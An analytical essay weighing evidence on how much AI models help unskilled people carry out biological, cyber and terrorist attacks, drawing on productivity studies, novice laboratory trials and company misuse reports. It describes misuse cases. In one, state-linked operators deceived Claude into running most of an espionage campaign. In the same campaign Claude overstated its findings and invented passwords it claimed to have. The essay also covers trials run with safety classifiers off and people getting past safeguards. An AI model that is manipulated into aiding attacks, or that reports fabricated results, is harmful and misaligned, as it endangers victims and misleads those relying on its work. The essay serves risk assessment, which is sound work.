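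Many terrorists have been well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that ability and motive rarely coincide. Amodei replies that difficult attacks select for ability. Suppose 10 skilled and 1,000 unskilled people attempt a difficult attack, and half of the skilled people succeed but only one in 10,000 of the unskilled. On average, five skilled and 0.1 unskilled people would succeed, so nearly all successful attackers would be skilled even though 99% of those who tried were not. If a model raised the unskilled success rate to 1%, an average of ten unskilled people would succeed, twice as many as the skilled.

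This reply is less convincing for shootings and simple bombings, which don't require much ability. If the people who commit those attacks are also well educated, something else must explain why. But a well-educated person can still lack the skill to make a particular weapon. Amodei thinks models could soon help someone like a terrorist with an engineering degree and no laboratory experience, so the evidence about education may even strengthen the case for his near-term worry.

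### Who gains most from AI at work

Studies of ordinary jobs offer some indirect evidence about who benefits from a model's help. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30% more. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

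Agents using the assistant did as well after two months in the job as unassisted agents did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents kept some of the gain when the assistant stopped working, so they had apparently learned from it.

Other studies also found that AI help narrowed the gap between workers. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT to about half of 453 professionals for a set of writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023) quotes their finding that inequality between workers fell. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which less experienced programmers gained the most from a coding assistant.

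The help can become harmful when a task is beyond the model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks, about developing and launching a new shoe, suited the model well. Compared with consultants without GPT-4, those with it completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher. The weaker half of the consultants gained more than the stronger half.

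Other consultants worked on a business case in which the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of those working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups may be partly due to chance, but the introduction clearly didn't solve the problem.

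Graders who didn't know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. Many of the consultants missed the model's mistake even though they were working in their own field. Someone with no training would presumably have even more trouble noticing that a fluent answer was wrong.

The levelling results may not apply to offenders with no relevant training. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* points out that most of this evidence comes from within firms and occupations, where hiring has already narrowed differences in education. Boston Consulting Group hires only about 1% of its applicants, so even its weaker consultants are not novices.

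Studies outside such firms have had mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention two. In Choi and Schwarcz's study of law exams, the weakest students benefited enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it. In a study of small businesses in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse. This may be because a model can write most of an exam answer itself, whereas a business owner has to decide which advice fits the business and then carry it out. Building a weapon is more like running a business, since the builder also has to judge the advice and act on it.

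In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Participants' ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) also emphasises users' ability to evaluate what a model produces, along with their expertise.

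This finding suggests ignorance of biology may not stop an offender, because a person with no background could still be good at questioning and checking a model. But the participants only had to learn about a subject and complete a task, not make anything work in a laboratory. Anand and Idan also found that giving people conceptual maps of the subject made their results more even, which suggests a better-organised guide could make up for some of the missing skill.

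AI can also make work look better without improving its results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI can improve conversations with customers without improving how well their problems get resolved. Similarly, a model could help an offender write a much more professional plan without making the offender more likely to succeed.

### What written instructions leave out

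People have long predicted that some new technology would let amateurs build biological weapons. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which disputes several such predictions, quotes a 2008 article that imagined "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a garage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, says people have made this "de-skilling" argument about one innovation after another since the 1980s. She thinks those who make it overestimate what written information can do and underestimate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and instructions don't fully convey.

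Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until scientists from the institute joined them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise. The effort took five years, although the factory had far more staff and resources than any lone offender.

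The example is strong evidence that a written protocol isn't enough to run a military production line, but weaker evidence about a lone attacker with a model, who might settle for something much cruder. The attacker could also ask the model questions, which the factory's staff couldn't do with the protocol, and the answers might replace part of the scientists' visit.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably reply that AI help could replace only a small part of the skills and knowledge that unskilled offenders lack. People pass on some skills only by working side by side for a long time, often without either person noticing. Other knowledge is spread across a team or organisation, so no single member has all of it. Covert groups find such knowledge especially hard to build up because the way they organise to avoid detection also makes learning harder.

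Models can sometimes pick up skills that nobody has written down as rules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled support agents using an AI assistant began to write more like skilled ones, and they suggest that the assistant had captured the habits of the best workers. But everything a support agent does in a chat is text, so the model had complete examples to learn from, whereas laboratory work leaves no complete written record.

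Building a biological weapon also takes more than one skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that threat assessments concentrate on designing the agent and neglect production, testing and delivery, which each need different expertise. Contamination and failures at intermediate stages caused serious problems even for the American and Soviet programmes. If she is right, a model could score very well on a benchmark about designing an agent without bringing an offender close to having a weapon.

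Some obstacles have little to do with knowledge. One of Olvera's experts, Michael Montague, started with 400,000 to 700,000 Americans with relevant jobs or training. He assumed that one in ten has the knowledge for an especially difficult step, one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. That left 40 to 70 people. If a model gave the whole group the missing knowledge, his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but a lack of equipment or privacy would still stop more than 99% of the group.

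The other expert, Matt Sharkey of RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone. He and Montague disagreed mainly about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night, a risk to the offender that a model can do little to reduce.

### Whether offenders would choose the help

Even people who could make a biological weapon might prefer another means of attack. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed think that attackers weigh benefits and drawbacks, and that a gun, bomb, chemical weapon or cyberattack is almost always a better choice for them. These options are cheaper, faster and easier to control, whereas an attacker can't control when a virus spreads, and it can infect their own side.

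Olvera adds that AI makes these alternatives easier too, so it doesn't yet do much to change which weapon an attacker would choose. This is reassuring about biological weapons but less so about misuse in general, because if a model makes every kind of attack somewhat easier, attackers may keep choosing the same weapons and do more harm with them.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely heard, is that the people who would gain most from a model may not use it for a biological attack. Such an attack doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it could well infect the attacker. It would also take months, even with a model's guidance, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Many would presumably plan badly too. Olvera notes that AI can improve people's planning and coordination, but an impulsive person would still have to keep following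 the plan.

Amodei doesn't find this reassuring enough. Motives can change, and some ideological terrorists are patient. The 9/11 hijackers, for example, spent a long time preparing. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over a few years and millions of people, because only one person with a very rare motive needs to succeed.

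The sceptics and Amodei are partly discussing different quantities. The practitioners' reasoning suggests that the chance of a typical violent person trying such an attack may well be close to zero. But the expected harm also depends on how many violent people there are and how bad one successful attack would be, and Amodei thinks casualties could reach the millions. Evidence about typical offenders is therefore useful, but it can't rule out the kind of attack he fears.

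### A chain of six steps

Simple arithmetic shows how the same model could matter greatly or little. Suppose an attack has six steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others. The chance that the attack succeeds is then the six individual chances multiplied together.

| Person | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no model | 0.2 | 0.00006 |
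| Unskilled, model helps with one step | 0.8 once, 0.2 five times | 0.0003 |
| Unskilled, model helps with every step | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Unskilled, model helps with five steps but one is stuck at 0.1 | 0.8 five times, 0.1 once | 0.03 |
| Skilled, no model | 0.9 | 0.53 |

These chances are invented. They are also not percentiles, so a model at the 80th percentile doesn't give its user a 0.8 chance of completing a step.

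The unskilled person's chance rises about 4,000-fold if the model helps with every step. If it helps with only one step, their chance is still below one in 3,000, which is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to judging a technology by a single stage. The skilled person already succeeds 53% of the time, so no amount of help could double their chance.

A single difficult step can greatly reduce the danger, but only if it is very difficult. If the chance of success at one step stays at 0.1, the overall chance is an eighth of what it would be with help on every step, but still about 500 times the starting chance. If the chance at that step were one in 10,000, perhaps because it required a laboratory the person couldn't enter, the overall chance couldn't exceed one in 10,000, even with perfect help on the other five steps.

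Small improvements at each step also multiply. Raising the chance of success at each step from 0.2 to 0.24 roughly triples the overall chance, to about one in 5,000. Amodei's "doubling or tripling" could therefore be accurate and still leave an unskilled person almost certain to fail. The trend would still be worth watching, because similar improvements over several generations of models compound quickly.

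The huge multiplier depends on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that the 0.2 is an average over people, one in five of whom can complete every step while the rest can't complete any. Then 20% succeed without a model, and if a model raised that share to 80%, success would become only four times as common. Real skills probably fall between these two cases, since someone careful at one step is likely to be careful at the next.

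### When a model's errors protect people

Occasional bad advice from a model could hurt an honest user, but it could also make an attack fail. Suppose an offender needs 300 pieces of advice over several months, the model gets 99% of them right, and any error the offender doesn't fix ruins the attempt. If the offender can't recognise errors, they ruin the attempt about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). If the offender notices and fixes nine errors in ten, this falls to about 26%.

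Retrying can help about as much as a model does. By the pass@k formula, a person with a 0.2 chance of completing a step on each attempt has about a 0.79 chance of completing it within seven independent attempts, provided they can tell when one has worked. With the model's help, the chance in the table is 0.8.

A model's rare errors therefore protect against misuse only if users can't detect them or try again. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that non-experts can't detect them. She cites experiments in which AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss, and adds that even correct instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills.

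But an offender can sometimes get past bad advice without recognising it in advance, by seeing that something didn't work, describing what happened and asking the model what to try next. Someone with no idea why a printer is broken can still fix it this way, because they can see whether a page comes out. Amodei's comparison with tech support fits tasks where the user can see whether a step worked.

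A model's mistakes are harder for an unskilled user to correct when the results are hard to see. A beginner in a laboratory may not be able to tell whether an experiment has worked, and an early mistake may stay hidden until weeks of later work have failed. Each new attempt takes time and materials, and some tests could attract the attention of neighbours or the police. In much of computer hacking, by contrast, a program either runs or returns an error within seconds, and trying again takes little time or money. A model's mistakes are therefore likely to hinder a hacker much less than someone trying to make a biological weapon.

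This protection will probably weaken over time in both fields, because developers have good reason to remove errors for honest users. A model that helps a student find out why a legitimate experiment failed could help an offender in the same way unless it refuses.

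## What biology trials found about help for novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who later helped run a laboratory trial. This result doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner do the work by hand. Earlier public studies, including ones by RAND and OpenAI researchers in 2023 and 2024, mostly tested whether models helped people plan or find information. The few that involved laboratory work were very small or very short.

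### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

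Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no scientific instruction. Their tasks resembled parts of the work of making a virus, but used a harmless one. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

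| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with models and five without. The table shows no statistically significant differences between the groups on the core and extra tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the model group did significantly better at cell culture (80% against 62.5%). That one result could be luck, because they compared the groups on several tasks and counted participants in two ways.

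### What nine completions can show

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with models cutting that to 1.6% or raising it to 17%. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have meant about 45 completions instead of nine. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance would take at least 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

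The trial did rule out the effect that many experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models were 27%, four or fewer completions among 77 participants would happen about once in a million trials. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts (30% without models and 40% with them), perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

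Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. This estimate is steadier than the main result because it uses tasks that many people completed, but it assumes that how much AI helps with those tasks indicates how much it helps with the harder ones.

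A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to a gain of about 2.7-fold for the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.32-fold gain for the sequence, or about two more successes per hundred novices if the starting rate is 6.6%. The tasks were clearly not independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 18% and 12% in the table already include success at both. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have completed everything. The actual rates were two to three times as high, which suggests that the same few capable people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production.

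The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones. Still, it's a reason to think models helped people get started, and some of them might have finished if the trial had run longer than eight weeks.

### What participants found useful

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach practical laboratory skills better than text. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, though, because participants could switch between many of them and may have split their ratings.

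People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for a model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group became less convinced that the models were helping. The internet group, who couldn't use the models, became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, and the estimate is imprecise, so this doesn't show that the models' advice was useless. The models seem to have been most useful for routine instructions. They did worse at cloning, where participants needed advice specific to their materials and the models often got it wrong. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally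 often.

### Larger gains on computer-based tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains with similar models when novices worked only on computers. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and over 17% when they could consult several models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high.

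On the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of o3's high rank, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had longer, so the extra time may explain some of this advantage.

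Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 worked on longer problems, many of which required programming. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at getting answers from models than a typical beginner. The gain is too large and consistent for these weaknesses to explain all of it, but they make its exact size uncertain.

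A long virology problem was an exception. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and the model group did no better (53.4% against 58.2%). Perhaps much of the models' usual benefit came from finding the right information, which the paper had already supplied. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions left something out and the models refused some requests.

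Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while assisted novices averaged 25.3%. Many novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. The gap has probably grown since then. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help.

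Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion seems too strong, because participants who didn't mention a safeguard may never have encountered one, and a test question may look more innocent than a request from someone who intends harm.

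### Why a good test score doesn't carry over to the laboratory

The two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. The lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval works out to a gain of about 2.4 times, which is within the range Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task. But the best estimates, 3.5 and 1.4 times, are far enough apart to need an explanation.

Experts write the questions on a written test, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant details, so a novice can give them to a model unchanged. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly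 produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The test and the trial also score partial success differently. A test-taker who improves from 5.1% to 27.7% has made a large gain, even though nearly three in four answers are still wrong. In the trial's main measure, a participant who completed two of the three core tasks counted the same as one who never started. Better advice can therefore raise test scores well before it helps more participants complete all three tasks.

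The most familiar explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, and the trial gives it mixed support. Few people finished the whole sequence, and participants valued video demonstrations, which both fit this explanation. But researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and it was easier than they expected, with 55% of the internet group managing it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Their argument draws on their own laboratory experience and deserves some weight, but it doesn't explain why 94% of participants failed to complete three tasks with all the equipment provided.

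The models gave bad advice, which is part of the answer. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the cloning task. They found that only 29 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked on their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 of the group's 77 people as choosing the right materials. Because only 12 of those 56 succeeded, most seemed to have failed at the lab work, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

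Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The 41% may overestimate the success rate for everyone, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. If it did apply to everyone, and all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. On this reading, the models' mistakes protected against misuse, as the previous section suggested they might.

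### What newer models might change

The models in these studies are several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best evidence about those models is indirect.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and are much better at handling the badly written prompts that novices write. The researchers therefore think a future trial could find more uplift. But the finding is about the quality of advice, so it can't show how many people would complete the physical work.

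Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to make such a decision. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria for a good decision, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. Unlike an expert, a novice probably couldn't supply that hint.

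LabBench is a company's own benchmark with few tasks, and its criteria are based on what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. The problem it identifies is still plausible. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, says that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

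After learning that 5.2% of novices with models had completed the core tasks in the trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted only small increases, to 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had already overestimated the effect once and may now be underestimating it. They presumably didn't know how many participants had been following bad advice.

They also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, counting accidents as well as attacks. Their median was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, they would put the chance at 0.7%. They thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents or skilled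 people, or if novices face obstacles that the trial left out.

The trial left out some large obstacles, such as acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory, hiding the work and joining the separate tasks into one project. For all these reasons, 5.2% is probably far higher than the success rate of a real beginner attempting something dangerous. The trial's estimate of how much models help could be too low, because an offender might have more than eight weeks to learn how to use a model and other people might build tools that make models easier to use. It could also be too high, because models may help less with the obstacles that the trial left out.

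Repeating the trial would be expensive but not prohibitively so. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Time was the larger problem. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used before each release are still a good guide.

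### Skilled users may gain more

A model might also help people other than novices. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These judgements are compatible with each other, because a model could help a capable group do something already known without enabling it to invent anything new. They are also compatible with the laboratory trial, because the same model could help a well-resourced group a lot and a lone novice very little. Such a group can hire people who know how to do the work, recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It may also have the equipment and privacy that most individuals lack, so good advice could be the main thing it is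 missing.

This would reverse the pattern in many of the workplace studies, where the least skilled gained most. Skilled people have little to gain on tasks they already do well, so the difference would matter most for work that even experts usually fail at. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents let more people use specialised biological design software and let experts test far more designs than before.

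Anthropic's judgement is a developer's assessment of its own model, and the 2025 trial tested much weaker models, so neither shows that unskilled users would gain little from Mythos 5. Some older evidence suggests that models help novices. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Such trials had only about eight to ten participants, and planning is the part of the task where a model should help most.

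A public trial of skilled users would be harder to run than one with novices. According to METR, expert teams are harder to recruit, and researchers would need stricter oversight for work that could be dangerous. They would also have to define success for a task nobody has done before, whereas Hong and colleagues could check each sample against an established result.

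## What observed crime and terrorism show

Company reports, court cases and interviews now describe many real offenders who used AI. Unlike volunteers in a trial, these offenders chose their own tasks. The sources provide a fair amount of information about who the offenders were and how skilled they were, but much less about whether they would have failed without AI.

### Low-skilled criminals and professional spies

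Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one of the clearest examples of an unskilled offender, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller probably could not have written it without the model, but still had to find buyers, and a buyer had to get the software onto somebody's computer.

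Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

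Those few minutes still took expertise. The operators chose the targets, built the system that connected Claude to standard security tools, and deceived Claude into taking part. They decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to keep. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators also had to check its work for errors that a novice might have missed.

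If the operators' time was the main limit, handing 80% to 90% of the work to AI would let the same team, which apparently already knew how to hack, run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. That may be true, but this campaign isn't evidence for it, because a well-resourced state group ran it.

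Anthropic goes further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), claiming that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. That report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People still did part of the work in every operation, as they did in the earlier cases.

| Case | What the model did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
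| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Generated the ransomware | Sold it |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Chose targets, built the system, checked results, approved key steps |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Nearly all the work in one theft of login data from more than 40 companies | Chose targets, reviewed stolen data, demanded money |
| Russian-linked espionage group, 2026 | Much of the operation, including changing its tools when security software detected them | Chose targets and refined the automated process |

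Anthropic uses the ShinyHunters case as one of its main examples of AI making up for a lack of skill, yet it describes the people behind such attacks as "advanced threat actors". The case better supports a narrower claim in the same report, that individuals can now do work that used to take a large team with specialised tools. According to CyberScoop, the report also covers Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation developing ways to exploit software flaws. They may be closer to unskilled, though students who can organise that are hardly typical beginners.

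AI help can also leave an offender with very uneven abilities. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a huge automated operation to harvest passwords and other credentials, but left parts of their infrastructure exposed, including some of their own credentials.

### Skill among 832 banned accounts

A few striking cases can't show how much skill usually matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

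Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that users are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

The score measures how worrying an account looked to Anthropic, however, and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The sample may also make skill look less important than it is, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and knew enough about. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either very skilled or very dependent on the model, the sample will miss unskilled people who used the model little. Those people would score low on both skill and risk, so leaving them out weakens the correlation between the two. Guru and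 colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

Most of these users were not running a campaign like GTG-1002's. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Academic research suggests less change so far. As of spring 2026, research on how cybercriminals adopt AI tools, including work by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, had not found that AI was significantly disrupting the criminal economy. This is compatible with the company reports if a few offenders gain a lot from AI while most carry on as before.

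### Schneier on skill and ability

In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that computers have separated skill from ability, which used to go together. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but whatever they could do depended on what they knew. "Script kiddies" then gained the ability without the skill by running attack tools that other people had written. Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap much faster, because a model can carry out an attack with little direction.

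Schneier worries about this because people who gain an ability without training don't belong to a profession or share its norms. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare, and he thinks this is because years of training also instil a moral code. His argument is close to Amodei's about ability and motive, and adds a specific reason why the two seldom occur together.

A commenter called Winter suggested another reason: long training screens out impulsive people, and teachers fail students they consider dangerous. If Winter is right, impulsiveness would remain more of an obstacle to making a biological weapon than to hacking. Schneier's explanation also fits medicine better than cybercrime, which requires no comparable licence and which many skilled people commit.

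Unskilled attackers, or script kiddies, could already buy or download attack tools before language models existed, so a model's uplift is only what it adds to those tools. Another commenter argued that a larger number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is roughly true when they all run the same tool in the same way, but less true when a model can adapt the attack to each target or change it after a defender blocks it.

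Schneier doesn't expect companies' safeguards to work for long. He says smaller open models, which anyone can run without supervision, are just as good as the leading closed ones. He also thinks developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge from their models, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. He hopes defenders will use AI too.

The claim about open models seems too strong. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a leading open model. The model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Schneier's conclusion could still prove right later if open models keep improving.

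Governments have been more cautious than Schneier about the details but share his sense of urgency. He quotes a statement in which the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The agencies' practical advice is mostly what security professionals have recommended for decades, which suggests that AI is increasing the number and speed of attacks more than it is creating new kinds.

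### Two views of terrorism

Counterterrorism researchers disagreed sharply in 2026 about how much AI helps terrorists. Sceptics argue that it makes them more efficient at tasks such as propaganda and research, but that there is limited evidence that it has significantly increased their ability to carry out attacks. Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Earlier warnings about new technology also look exaggerated now. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks on the US, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

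*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly predicts that lower-level attackers will become modestly more competent. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and an AI model can't remove those problems.

The more pessimistic view is that terrorists, many of whom are well educated, will probably be able to create pathogens with the help of AI and synthetic biology. Gambetta and Hertog looked at the education of 335 terrorists and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university. The technology is also advancing. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of which were pathogens.

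History is a problem for this view, as its proponents acknowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 nerve gas attack in a crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people, or slightly more by some counts. Islamic State governed millions of people and could tax them, yet made only weak mustard gas. Education and money weren't enough for either group, so the pessimists' view depends on AI supplying whatever was missing. The trial with novices can't show whether it would, because a funded group with scientists is closer to the skilled users whom no public trial has tested.

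The sceptics mainly describe what terrorists have done, while the pessimists focus on what terrorists may soon be able to do. A few well-documented attacks could therefore prove the sceptics wrong, but several years without such attacks would only slowly weaken the pessimists' case.

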